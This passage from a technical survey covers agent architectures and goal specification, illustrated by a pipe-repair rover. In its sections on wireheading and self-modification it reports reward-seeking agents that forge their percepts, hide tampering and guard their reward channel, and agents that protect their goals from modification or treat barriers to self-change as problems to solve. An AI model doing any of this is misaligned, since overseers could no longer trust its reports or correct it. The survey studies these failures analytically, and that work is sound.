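With equal weights, the rover drives around the water. If the configurator doubles the critic's weight because the leak is urgent, the rover drives through it. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immune to learning and outside modification, to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But only the individual terms $IC_i$ are fixed. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, so a badly trained configurator could make the rover ignore its low battery without changing any hard-wired term.

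Planning like this is slow, and because the agent has only one world model, it can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a faster mode, in which a trained policy turns the perceived state directly into an action. The system can train this policy to imitate the results of planning. After planning its way around enough puddles, the rover would steer around them without simulating anything.

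For longer tasks, LeCun proposes planning at several levels. The top level's "actions" are conditions for the level below to meet. If the condition is "be at the door in two minutes", the lower level searches for wheel movements that satisfy it.

### What researchers had built by late 2026

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed several details of the design that were still undefined, including how to train the critic, build the configurator, and use the short-term memory. Most of the later progress has been on perception and the world model.

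LeCun's preferred world model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a learned summary of what happens next, not every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the movement of individual leaves. V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video, according to *RoboJEPA* (2026). A version called V-JEPA 2-AC then learned to predict the effects of actions from a small amount of robot data. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that this version could pick up and put down objects using robot arms in two laboratories, without further training for the task.

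People gave V-JEPA 2-AC its goals as three images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The system planned towards these images for 4, 10 and 4 time steps respectively. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that it took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generates pixels. At one action per step, even V-JEPA 2-AC would need nearly five minutes of planning to move one object.

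Later work has improved the world model. *RoboJEPA* trains the action predictor on data from many kinds of robot. A summary can be easy to predict and yet omit what a robot needs for control. To address this, *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model to infer which action led from one state to the next, and to match its summaries to the robot's physical position and motion. Its planner succeeded in 100% of trials on a simple navigation task called TwoRoom, 98% on pushing a block into place, and 87% on moving cubes.

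The rest of LeCun's design is much less complete. These planners usually minimise the distance between the predicted state and the goal instead of using hard-wired drives and a critic, as *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) explains. *VJEPA* (2026) notes that LeCun described the multi-level version only conceptually. It also proposes a model that predicts probabilities over possible futures, whereas earlier models predict a single outcome. According to *From Generation to Simulation*, however, only theory and toy experiments support this approach.

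*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) repeats the criticism that the configurator is underspecified, which still seems fair. In V-JEPA 2's robot experiments, the people who chose the goal images did part of the configurator's job. LeCun's short-term memory stores a time with each state and allows retrieval by time, so the paper is mistaken when it claims that this memory has no indexing by time. A better objection is that the design has no durable store of facts. If a wall in the building moved, the rover could hold the change in temporary memory or retrain its world model, but it would have nowhere to record the change permanently.

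### Sifakis's World and Self

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on model checking, centres his design on a knowledge base that every module can read and update. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) argues that a world model can predict what might happen but cannot determine what the agent should do. He argues that the agent also needs explicit goals, rules and values, all of which he puts in the knowledge base.

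The agent's state has two parts. The World is everything outside the agent, including physical objects, other agents and social rules. The Self is the agent's own hardware, software and knowledge. For the rover, a locked door is part of the World, and the controller file is part of the Self. Sifakis calls the distinction conceptual because the two constantly affect each other. He also separates controllable actions, which the agent chooses, from uncontrollable ones, such as a technician locking the door.

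The knowledge base describes the agent under four headings. The examples here are for the rover.

| Heading | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Invariant goals | Never hit a person |
| | Transient goals | Tag the pipe in room 2 |
| Faculties | Capabilities | Can climb a low step |
| | Competencies (reasoning skills) | Can predict where a person will walk |
| | Aptitudes (social skills) | Can ask a technician for help |
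| | Authority | May order another rover to move |
| Integration conditions | Physical constraints | A closed door blocks the way |
| | Norms | Keep out of the server room |
| | Value systems | Saving ten minutes is worth 2% of the charge |
| Operating conditions | Survival | Enough charge and memory |
| | Safety and security | No intruder has altered the controller file |
| | Self-fulfilment (ability to adapt and improve) | The map is up to date |
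| | Social recognition | Technicians trust its reports |

An invariant goal is never complete, because the agent must respect it at all times. A transient goal lasts until the agent achieves or abandons it. The agent needs both, since a rover that only avoided collisions could do so by never moving.

Physical constraints also differ from norms. The rover can drive past a "no entry" sign but not through a closed door. Sifakis allows an agent to break a norm for a goal it values more, but the norm still applies, and the agent may face a penalty.

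Operating conditions are what the agent needs to keep pursuing its mission. They can be social as well as physical. In one of Sifakis's examples, a factory robot with faulty sensors delivers several packages to the wrong places, and the other agents stop relying on it. It could respond by requesting a sensor check or offering to make test deliveries.

### The three modules and the car with a low battery

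Sifakis's perception module turns raw sensor data into a description of the World and checks whether the description is plausible. For example, a traffic light that seems to hang in the middle of a field should trigger an alert or a second look.

The reactive module responds to changes in the World. Its situation-awareness function predicts how the situation could develop, using a tree that alternates the agent's possible actions with the environment's possible responses. Its decision-making function then selects a plan and executes the first action, and perceiving the result starts the next cycle. Sifakis wants plans that preserve the invariant goals whatever the environment does and keep the transient goals reachable. Such plans are difficult to find because the tree branches at each response as well as each action, so it grows even faster than the search tree in classical planning.

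The proactive module monitors the Self. Sifakis illustrates it with a self-driving car whose operating conditions include a battery charge of at least 15%:

1. The charge falls below 15%, and the self-awareness function finds that the condition no longer holds.
2. It generates a meta-goal, which is a set of goals that could each restore the condition: recharge at station A, recharge at station B, or return to base.
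3. The choice-making function rejects any option that is out of range or otherwise not feasible, and compares the rest using the car's norms and values.
4. It sends the chosen goal to the reactive module as a transient goal.
5. The reactive module plans the trip and carries it out, while still avoiding collisions and respecting the other invariant goals.

Suppose the car has 20 km of range left. Station A is 8 km away with a half-hour queue, and the base is 12 km away with an available charger. Station B is out of range at 25 km. At 30 km/h, the car could start charging in 46 minutes at station A or in 24 minutes at the base. It should return to base if it values saving time more, and go to station A if it values saving energy more.

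The condition has already failed when this process begins, so the threshold must leave enough charge for the trip. Sifakis also allows conditions that depend on AI monitors, which could predict a failure before it happens.

### Four differences from belief-desire-intention models

Sifakis says that his architecture shares ideas with belief-desire-intention (BDI) models, but he lists four differences:

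- Many BDI programs select plans from a library, whereas his agent constructs plans as it goes, so it can handle situations that its designers did not anticipate.
- BDI models generally treat perception as a source of events that update beliefs. His architecture has a separate module that builds a description of the World from sensor data.
- BDI agents mainly respond to events in the light of their beliefs, desires and intentions. His agent also monitors its own condition and generates goals to maintain it.
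- His architecture makes physical constraints, norms and values explicit parts of planning. Some extensions of BDI include norms, but the standard model does not centre on them.

Some of these are differences of emphasis. A BDI programmer could write a plan that starts whenever the battery is low, and research on goal life-cycles already covered monitoring goals of this kind. The difference in perception is more substantial because a BDI program usually receives facts such as "the door is locked" ready-made. BDI theories specify when an agent may drop an intention, but Sifakis gives no such rule for transient goals. If the car's chosen station turned out to be closed, his architecture would let the car choose another but would not determine how long it should keep trying the first.

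### A robot architecture with its loop in equations

Sifakis describes his loop in words and diagrams. Qin and colleagues write the loop of their robot architecture, AEROS, as equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
s_t &= (m_t, w_t), & \tau_t &= \mathcal{F}(o_t, s_t) = \{\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k\}, \\
a_t &= \sigma_i(s_t), & a'_t &= \Pi(a_t) .
\end{aligned}$$

The robot's state $s_t$ consists of its memory $m_t$ and its world model $w_t$. Given an observation $o_t$, the planner $\mathcal{F}$ produces a task $\tau_t$, which is a sequence of skills such as "cross" and "tag". The planner could be a set of rules or a language model. Each skill proposes an action, which the filter $\Pi$ either passes unchanged or blocks. Engineers can install new skills as packages, but the planner still chooses which skills to use and the filter still checks every action.

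The equations do not specify how $s_t$ becomes $s_{t+1}$, so they do not determine what the rover will believe or do after two conflicting readings.

Qin and colleagues tested the design in simulation with a robot arm on tasks such as making dumplings. When the wrapper had a 30% chance of becoming misaligned, a robot that planned only once succeeded in 70 of 100 trials, while one that replanned after every step succeeded in all 100. The filter made no errors in 1,800 checks, although the researchers point out that its rules guarantee this result.

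Sifakis objects to filters of this kind because they usually check one action at a time. A rover might pass every check as it drives down a long corridor and still end up without enough charge to return. Preventing this requires making the safety condition part of the planning. AEROS could include a rule about the charge needed to return, but someone would have to anticipate the problem and write the rule.

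### How capable are present agents?

Sifakis says current AI agents can reserve a restaurant table or summarise a document but are far from reliable in the physical world, and he calls prediction and planning their "Achilles' heel". He also cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell AI agents really do.

As part of his case, Sifakis calculates that if each of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.9, and the agent cannot detect or correct errors, the whole task succeeds with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. He acknowledges that checking and retrying would help. An agent that noticed every failure and could retry each step once would succeed about 90% of the time.

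Current agents do some of this checking. Ferreira says they call tools, revise their plans and evaluate their progress until they judge a task complete, so the assumption behind the 35% figure does not fit them well. Sifakis's criticism of planning also concerns methods that reason without feedback from a changing environment. But Ferreira adds that most agents still wait for a request or another outside trigger, so they lack much of what Sifakis's proactive module would provide.

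Sifakis makes a stronger case about reliability. He describes a fleet of self-driving cars that blocked an intersection for hours because each car followed its own program and none could clear the resulting jam alone. He also reports that self-driving systems can handle a difficult traffic situation and then fail in an easier one, so passing the hardest tests does not guarantee passing easier ones.

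He wants safety-critical systems to fail only about once in $10^8$ hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about 300 million hours of driving without a failure, which would take 10,000 cars more than three years of driving day and night.

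## Whether a goal refers to percepts, to the world or to the agent's model of it

LeCun's cost module and Sifakis's knowledge base each store a goal inside the machine, but the goal also has to refer to something. Suppose the rover now carries one patch and has to repair the leak. After each job, the maintenance office inspects the pipe and sends the rover a score. The rover's goal could be a high score, a repaired pipe, or for its own model of the building to list the pipe as repaired.

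All three goals call for the same actions while everything works, but for different actions when the rover can achieve one goal without the others.

| Option open to the rover | Goal: a high score | Goal: a repaired pipe | Goal: a model that says "repaired" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the pipe while the office's radio is dead | No reason to | Does it | Does it |
| Forge the office's signal | Does it | No reason to | No reason to |
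| Write "repaired" into its own model | No reason to | No reason to | Does it |

A goal about percepts is the easiest to formalise because every model of an agent already includes percepts. It is also the easiest to satisfy by cheating, since the agent can alter its sensor inputs without bringing about the intended result in the world.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study agents that can rewrite their own percepts. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program $d_t$ for the box. If the environment outputs $o^e_t$, the agent receives

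$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t) .$$

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. In the rover, it could be software that intercepts camera images and radio messages before they reach the controller. Ring and Orseau intend it to represent any such shortcut, including reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward.

They compare four agents, which differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

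The reward-seeking agent uses the box, because it can set its own reward to the maximum of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar{r} + (1-p)$, so the agent turns to the box no later than when

$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}} .$$

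A rover that receives a reward of 0.8 per step without the box would use the box once it was 83% sure of having one. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent explores enough to become this sure.

The goal-seeking agent's goal is defined on its observations, such as a message confirming the repair, and each step of delay halves the goal's value. If the box can produce the message in one step and an actual repair takes ten, using the box has the higher expected value when $p$ exceeds $2^{1-10}$, or 1 in 512.

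The prediction-seeking agent earns utility whenever it predicts its next percept correctly, so it programs the box to show something easy to predict, such as a permanently black image.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, which requires percepts it could not have predicted. It wrote the box's program, so it learns little from the output. This argument covers only a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, but Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but a rover that sought only knowledge would have no particular reason to repair the pipe.

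The deluded agents differ in how much of the world they can still see. The reward seeker can forge its reward without changing the camera images, so it can still watch for anyone coming to disconnect the box. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker generally have to replace the images.

Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not full proofs. Their conclusion about reward-seeking agents is still hard to avoid, and it doesn't depend on a purpose-built box. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, imagines an agent that receives reward when smiling faces appear on its video feed. A capable agent would put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and guard it. Designers could penalise the agent whenever they caught it tampering, but this would also teach it not to get caught. More generally, Soares argues that maximising reward achieves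 the designer's goal only if achieving that goal is the easiest way to get the reward.

### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent should first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. Given a history $h$, the agent picks the most probable model,

$$q_0 = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q) ,$$

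where $\rho(q)$ is the prior probability of model $q$. The utility of the history is then

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z) .$$

Each $z$ is a possible sequence of the model's hidden states, and $u_{q_0}$ scores that sequence. For the rover, let $u_{q_0}$ be 1 if the pipe is repaired in $z$ and 0 otherwise. Then $u(h)$ is the probability that the pipe is repaired, given everything the rover has done and seen.

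The words "has done" matter because the history includes the decision to switch on the box. Suppose the leak is equally likely to be in either room. A rover that leaves the box off looks once, patches the room where the leak then seems more likely, and repairs the leak with probability 0.8. A rover that switches on the box sees a dry pipe in every image, so it learns nothing from looking and patches the right room with probability 0.5. It would fully achieve a goal of seeing dry pipes, but under Hibbard's utility function, switching on the box lowers its expected utility by 0.3.

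Hibbard's own example works the same way. A hidden variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable's current value. It can either observe the variable or overwrite its own observation. An agent that keeps observing is right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, so it averages $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. An agent that permanently overwrites its observation averages 0.5.

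The agent also has to discover that the variable and the observation differ. During a training period, it overwrites the observation for a step or two and then stops. The old value comes back, so something other than the observation must have stored it. The utility function is defined over whatever stored that value.

This is a good but limited answer to the delusion box. Hibbard gives two examples and no general proof. The agent protects its camera only because it still needs the information. He acknowledges that it would place no extra value on looking if it had perfectly learned a deterministic environment. The agent's model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer, and treats such mistakes as much simpler failures than self-delusion.

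Hibbard's formula recomputes the model from the history, so it does not cover a model that the agent can edit, such as the rover's, which is a file on its disk. If the rover evaluates the plan "write 'repaired' into the file" with its present model, it predicts that the pipe will still leak, so the plan has no value. If it uses the model it will have after the edit, the pipe counts as repaired and the plan gets the highest value. Only a rover that uses its present model is trying to get the pipe repaired. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) analyses the same choice for agents that can rewrite their utility function.

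### When the new model has no such thing as a repaired pipe

A designer who doesn't know what model the agent will learn can't define utility on that model. In Hibbard's approach, the designer instead writes a specification, such as "the leaking pipe is repaired", and the agent looks for a match in its model. The agent may find no match, or it may find one and lose it when a better model replaces the old one.

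An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model. If the agent changes its model, a goal stated in terms of the old ontology may no longer be defined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. De Blanc's example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that makes no reference to atoms, its utility function is no longer defined.

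De Blanc proposes to translate the goal. Let $O_0$ be the old ontology, $O_1$ the new one and $U$ the utility function on $O_0$. A map $\phi: O_1 \to O_0$ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the new utility function is $U \circ \phi$, the expected old utility of each new state. To choose $\phi$, he pairs it with a map in the other direction and adjusts both until each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state, predicting the effect of an action and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting directly. The two models' predictions of sensor readings should also match.

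He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best map sends each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one, and splits the new middle place almost evenly between the two old middle places. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been the second place from the left, the same map would have given a utility of 1 to the new second place and about 0.5 to the middle.

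De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and is intractable for large models. The search often got stuck, and the corridor result is the best of ten runs.

More seriously, the map preserves predictions, which may not be what the designer cared about. Suppose the rover's old model lists each pipe as leaking or repaired, while its new model records how fast every joint seeps, and every joint seeps a little. A seep too slow for the camera to detect behaves almost exactly like the old "repaired" state, so $\phi$ would probably count it as repaired, even though the water might still damage the floor underneath.

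Goals defined over percepts never face this crisis, because the possible percepts stay the same when the agent's model changes. De Blanc still rejects them, since a reward signal is only a proxy for changes in the world and the agent may manipulate it. A designer therefore has to choose between a goal that the agent can satisfy by manipulating its percepts and one that may become undefined as the agent revises its model.

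Soares places this difficulty within two larger problems. Naturalized induction asks how an agent can use its sensor data to infer a universe that contains and computes it. Naturalized interaction asks how the agent can achieve goals in that universe. For agents outside their environment, Solomonoff and Hutter specified which environments are possible, how to weight them and how to score an agent in each. Soares argues that all three are open for an embedded agent:

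- The possible environments should be those that contain the agent, but nobody has a precise definition of "contain". Cutting the list down to cheap programs does not help. A predictor that considers only environments using at most $t$ steps of computation per turn needs more than $t$ steps itself, so it rules out every universe that could run it.
- The weights should favour simple universes, but it is unclear how to measure simplicity over a set of possible realities that nobody has defined.
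- The score may depend on how the agent computes as well as on what it does. In one of Soares's examples, an agent can take one prize from a box, or take all ten by solving a hard computational problem. The box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent's processor.

Scoring also requires finding the goal's objects inside the environment. Soares considers the goal of making diamond, which looks as objective as possible and is defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. A scorer would have to find those atoms inside an arbitrary program, which might simulate quantum fields. Infra-Bayesian physicalism avoids this search by making goals refer to computations, but someone would still have to write down the computation that amounts to a repaired pipe.

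### Formulas about the state of the world

Logical goals seem to refer to the world directly. Linear temporal logic extends a classical planner's goal formula from the final state to whole runs. For example, "eventually repaired" is written $\Diamond\,\text{repaired}$, and "never flooded" is written $\Box\,\neg\text{flooded}$. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses a labelling function to list the basic propositions that are true in each state, and defines the value of a policy as the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

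Such formulas are easier to read than rewards, and an engineer can check separately whether a finished policy satisfies them. But they refer to the world only through the labelling function. Alur and colleagues take the labels from a simulator. A physical rover would have to get them from a camera and an image classifier, and then a delusion box could make $\Diamond\,\text{repaired}$ evaluate to true without a repair.

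Formulas can nevertheless express goals that simple rewards cannot. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest step, meaning the state, the action and perhaps the next state. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) considers a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The rover's version is to visit its charger exactly once, which in temporal logic is

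$$\neg p\ \mathsf{U}\ (p \wedge \bigcirc\Box\neg p) ,$$

where $p$ means "visits the charger", $\mathsf{U}$ means "until" and $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step".

Suppose the rover can either wait in the corridor or visit the charger and come back, and it maximises its long-run average reward. Every successful run ends with the rover waiting forever, so its average is the reward for waiting, the same as for a rover that never visits the charger. Any Markov reward that makes success optimal therefore also makes never visiting the charger optimal.

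A reward function with a small memory solves the problem. Such a function is called a reward machine, and it has a finite number of internal states. Here it needs three, for no visits, one visit and more than one, and it gives a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that reward machines can do this for every goal in linear temporal logic, even if the designer doesn't know the environment's transition probabilities. An agent can then learn an optimal policy in the limit, though no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal one within a bounded time.

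Discounting causes a different problem, because a discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a reward that arrives $n$ steps from now by $\gamma^n$. Suppose the rover can try a quick repair that works 70% of the time or a sure one that takes 20 steps. The sure repair is the better choice under the formula $\Diamond\,\text{repaired}$. But with a reward of 1 for the repair and $\gamma = 0.95$, the quick attempt is worth about 0.67 and the sure one 0.36. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 fixes this case, but the problem returns if the sure repair takes long enough. Alur and colleagues prove that no translation into discounted reward machines works for every formula if the environment stays unchanged.

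### What a Markov reward can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising expected total reward captures "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal.

If a goal is a single desired policy that needs no memory or randomness, the reward hypothesis is true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs a reward of +1 for the action that the policy prescribes in each state and −1 for any other. Such a reward can be constructed for any policy of this kind, so it is as uninformative as the utility functions that can make any deterministic policy optimal.

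Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider richer goals, such as a set of acceptable policies that should all be optimal while every other policy is worse. Suppose the rover must use its camera in one room and its microphone in the other, but it doesn't matter which it uses where. A reward that makes both arrangements optimal must make the camera and the microphone equally good in each room. But then using the camera in both rooms is optimal too, so no Markov reward can express this goal. "Always move in the same direction" can't be expressed for a similar reason. Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that takes any finite environment and any goal of these kinds, and either finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists.

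*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates this result as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set of policies. The original theorem is only that some do. An environment with one available action does not, because it has only one policy and any reward expresses it.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because a real learner rarely finds the best one. Under this standard, a Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, it cannot express "save charge while keeping expected flood damage below a limit". It also cannot, in general, make an agent risk-averse, so that the agent prefers a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Goals about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to get back to the dock", are also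 difficult. A designer can write a suitable reward for any one building by working out which places allow a return, but no single reward works in all buildings.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, find the exact boundary for preferences over histories. A Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard ones for expected utility: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth concerns what happens when the same step $t$ comes before two different histories. It must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which is the same for every pair of histories. Utility then has the form

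$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h) ,$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ in front. Visiting the charger exactly once breaks the fifth axiom. One visit is better than none, but if another visit comes first, adding a second is worse than not adding it. The factor would have to be negative.

Bowling and colleagues apply the theorem both to "subjective" goals, which are preferences over the agent's own observations, and to "objective" goals, which are preferences over what the designer observes. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the distinction matters when the agent has access to a delusion box, which lets it alter its own percepts. Even if the office computes the score from its own inspection of the pipe, the score still reaches the rover as a percept.

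Abel and Ho describe reward numbers as the syntax of a goal and a preference order over policies as its meaning. On this account, two reward functions express the same goal if they produce the same preference order. But when nobody can tamper with the score, a rover whose goal is a high score and one whose goal is a repaired pipe rank all policies in the same order. The preference order therefore doesn't determine whether a rover's goal is about the score or the pipe.

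### Goals as events that the agent expects to cause

A 2026 proposal derives an embedded agent's goals from its self-model. It defines these goals as events that are probable in the self-model but depend statistically on the agent's actions, so they are likely only if the agent acts to make them happen. For example, the rover expects the pipe to be repaired by tonight but would not expect this if it predicted that it would stay parked, so the repair is one of its goals.

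This approach needs no separate utility function, and after the model changes, the new self-model will still contain events of this kind. But nothing ensures that these events correspond to the old goals.

The definition also counts as goals some outcomes that an agent expects but does not want. Suppose the rover scrapes the door frame nine times out of ten when it crosses between rooms. It expects to scrape the frame tonight, and this will happen only if it drives. Scraping the frame therefore fits the definition as well as repairing the pipe does. The phrase "acts to make them happen" excludes scraping only if "to" means "in order to", and then the definition relies on the idea of a goal that it was supposed to explain. The definition also leaves out goals that an agent is unlikely to achieve. A rover that attempts a repair with a 10% chance of success does not expect the repair to happen,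 even though the repair is its goal.

Kenton and colleagues' test handles these cases better. The rover would still cross if someone widened the door so that the rover no longer scraped it, but it would not cross if someone moved the leak to the room the rover was already in.

Similar experiments could show what a particular rover's goal refers to. An experimenter could let the rover forge the office's signal or edit its own model, after making sure it had learned what each option did. If the rover did neither and used charge to check the patch instead, it would be hard to describe it as seeking a score or a model that shows its goal as met.

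Which kind of goal a designer should choose depends largely on what happens when the model changes. The strongest support for Hibbard's approach would be a proof that, for a broad class of learned models, some map like de Blanc's preserves the designer's ranking of outcomes. Evidence against it would be a pair of situations that the old model represents as identical but the designer ranks differently. No map based on the old model's predictions could then recover the ranking, and the rover would have to ask someone whether a slow seep counts as a repair.

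## Whether an agent that can rewrite itself keeps its goals

The rover stores its goal in a controller file that it can overwrite. It could give itself an easier goal, or install a faster controller that happens to pursue a different one. The best-known reason to expect it to do neither comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification.

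### Judging a new goal by the old one

An agent can judge a new goal only by its current one. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who wants it to burn them. If it adopted the arsonist's goal, it would later destroy the books it now values, so it has a strong reason to refuse. An agent would resist smaller changes for the same reason. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that a robot built to win chess games would not want to start valuing checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

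Omohundro doubts that designers could avoid the issue by forbidding self-modification. A capable agent that stood to gain from changing its code would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. Even an agent with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code might build a second agent to run the modified version.

He also describes some cases in which an agent would want to change its utility function:

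- The function might refer to its own stored copy. If an agent's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, the best thing it can do is overwrite that function.
- The function might take up a lot of memory, so that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use.
- Other agents might respond to the function. An agent that gives itself a goal of retaliating at any cost, and lets others see this, may never have to retaliate.

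Omohundro calls these cases odd, but agents that deal with one another could often face the last kind. He suggests that a defeated military system would accept a change that kept some of its goals rather than be destroyed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mentions an agent that makes itself always honour contracts so that others will trade with it.

*AI prediction case study 5* objects that the argument needs more assumptions than Omohundro states. If an AI could have any motivation that a human can have, humans should show the same drives, yet people are not expected utility maximisers and often make no effort to become more rational. Omohundro can reply that he is describing tendencies of very advanced systems, and that a designer could counteract those tendencies. But the objection is right that his argument does not specify what an agent has to be like before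 it will protect its goals.

### Policies and goals that the agent can replace

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, a 2016 paper by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter, answers that question with two models. In the first, policy modification, the agent outputs a pair at every step:

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\, p_{t+1}), \qquad \pi_{t+1} = \iota(p_{t+1}) .$$

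Here $\check{a}_t$ is an action on the world, such as looking, and $p_{t+1}$ is the name of the policy that will choose the next action. The function $\iota$ maps each name to a policy. For the rover, a name is the text of a controller file, and $\iota$ is the processor that runs the file. If the rover leaves its file unchanged, it chooses the name of its current policy again.

The model refers to policies by name because an action cannot contain just any policy. A policy gives an action for every history, and histories now include the names that the agent has chosen. For each name $p$, there is a history in which the rover looked, chose $p$ and saw "clear". We can define a policy that, after each of these histories, acts differently from the policy named $p$. This policy differs from every named policy, so it has no name, however long the list of names is.

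The best policy could be one of those without a name. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that a modeller can always add a name for a best policy, though this takes some care because each new name also gives the agent a new action.

Ordinary learning does not count as policy modification. A rover that has seen two readings for room 1 acts differently from one that has seen none, but both can be following the same rule for choosing actions based on their histories. The same is true of Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns by trial and error which action is worth most in each state.

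In the second model, utility modification, the agent outputs $(\check{a}_t, u_{t+1})$ and from then on follows a policy that is optimal for $u_{t+1}$. Every deterministic policy is optimal for some utility function, so an agent that can modify only its utility function can still change its behaviour in almost any way. The paper's example is a chess program that submits its moves as text. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 in all circumstances, so its utility no longer depends on winning.

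### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Whether the chess program uses the bug depends on how it values the future. Suppose that an agent at step 1 has the utility function $u_1$ and the policy $\pi$, and is evaluating an action $a_k$, to take now or later, that would install $u_{k+1}$ or $\pi_{k+1}$. Three ways of evaluating it are

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{he}}(h_{k-1}a_k) &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_{k+1}(h_k) + \gamma\, V^{\text{he},\pi}(h_k)\big] , \\
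Q^{\text{ig}}(h_{k-1}a_k) &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_1(h_k) + \gamma\, V^{\text{ig},\pi}(h_k)\big] , \\
Q^{\text{re}}(h_{k-1}a_k) &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_1(h_k) + \gamma\, V^{\text{re},\pi_{k+1}}(h_k)\big] .
\end{aligned}$$

The expectation is over the next percept, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and utilities lie between 0 and 1. In each case $V^{\pi}(h)$ is the value of doing what $\pi$ prescribes after $h$, so $V^{\pi}(h) = Q(h\,\pi(h))$.

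A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it installs a new one. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function but correctly predicts that the new policy will choose its later actions.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the rover's normal work yields 0.6 per step under its original utility function. A constant utility of $x$ per step then has a discounted total of $x/(1-0.9) = 10x$. The rover can set its utility function to a constant 1 during this step while still working normally. From the next step on, it would have no reason to work and would get only 0.1 per step under its original utility function.

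| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of setting its utility to 1 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ | $1 \times 10 = 10$ | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ | $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ | Either |
| Realistic | $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ | $0.6 + 0.9 \times (0.1 \times 10) = 1.5$ | Keeps its goal |

The ignorant rover assigns equal value to keeping its goal and changing it, because it expects to carry on working as before after the change. If it breaks the tie at random, it could choose the change and stop pursuing its present goal.

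### What the three theorems establish

The paper has one theorem for each type of agent. For hedonistic agents, a policy that sets utility to 1 at every step is optimal because it achieves $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any policy could achieve.

For ignorant agents, two policies that differ only in which modification they make at some step have the same value. (The theorem assumes that the available policies do not respond to past modifications.) An optimal ignorant agent may therefore leave itself unmodified or damage its own circuits.

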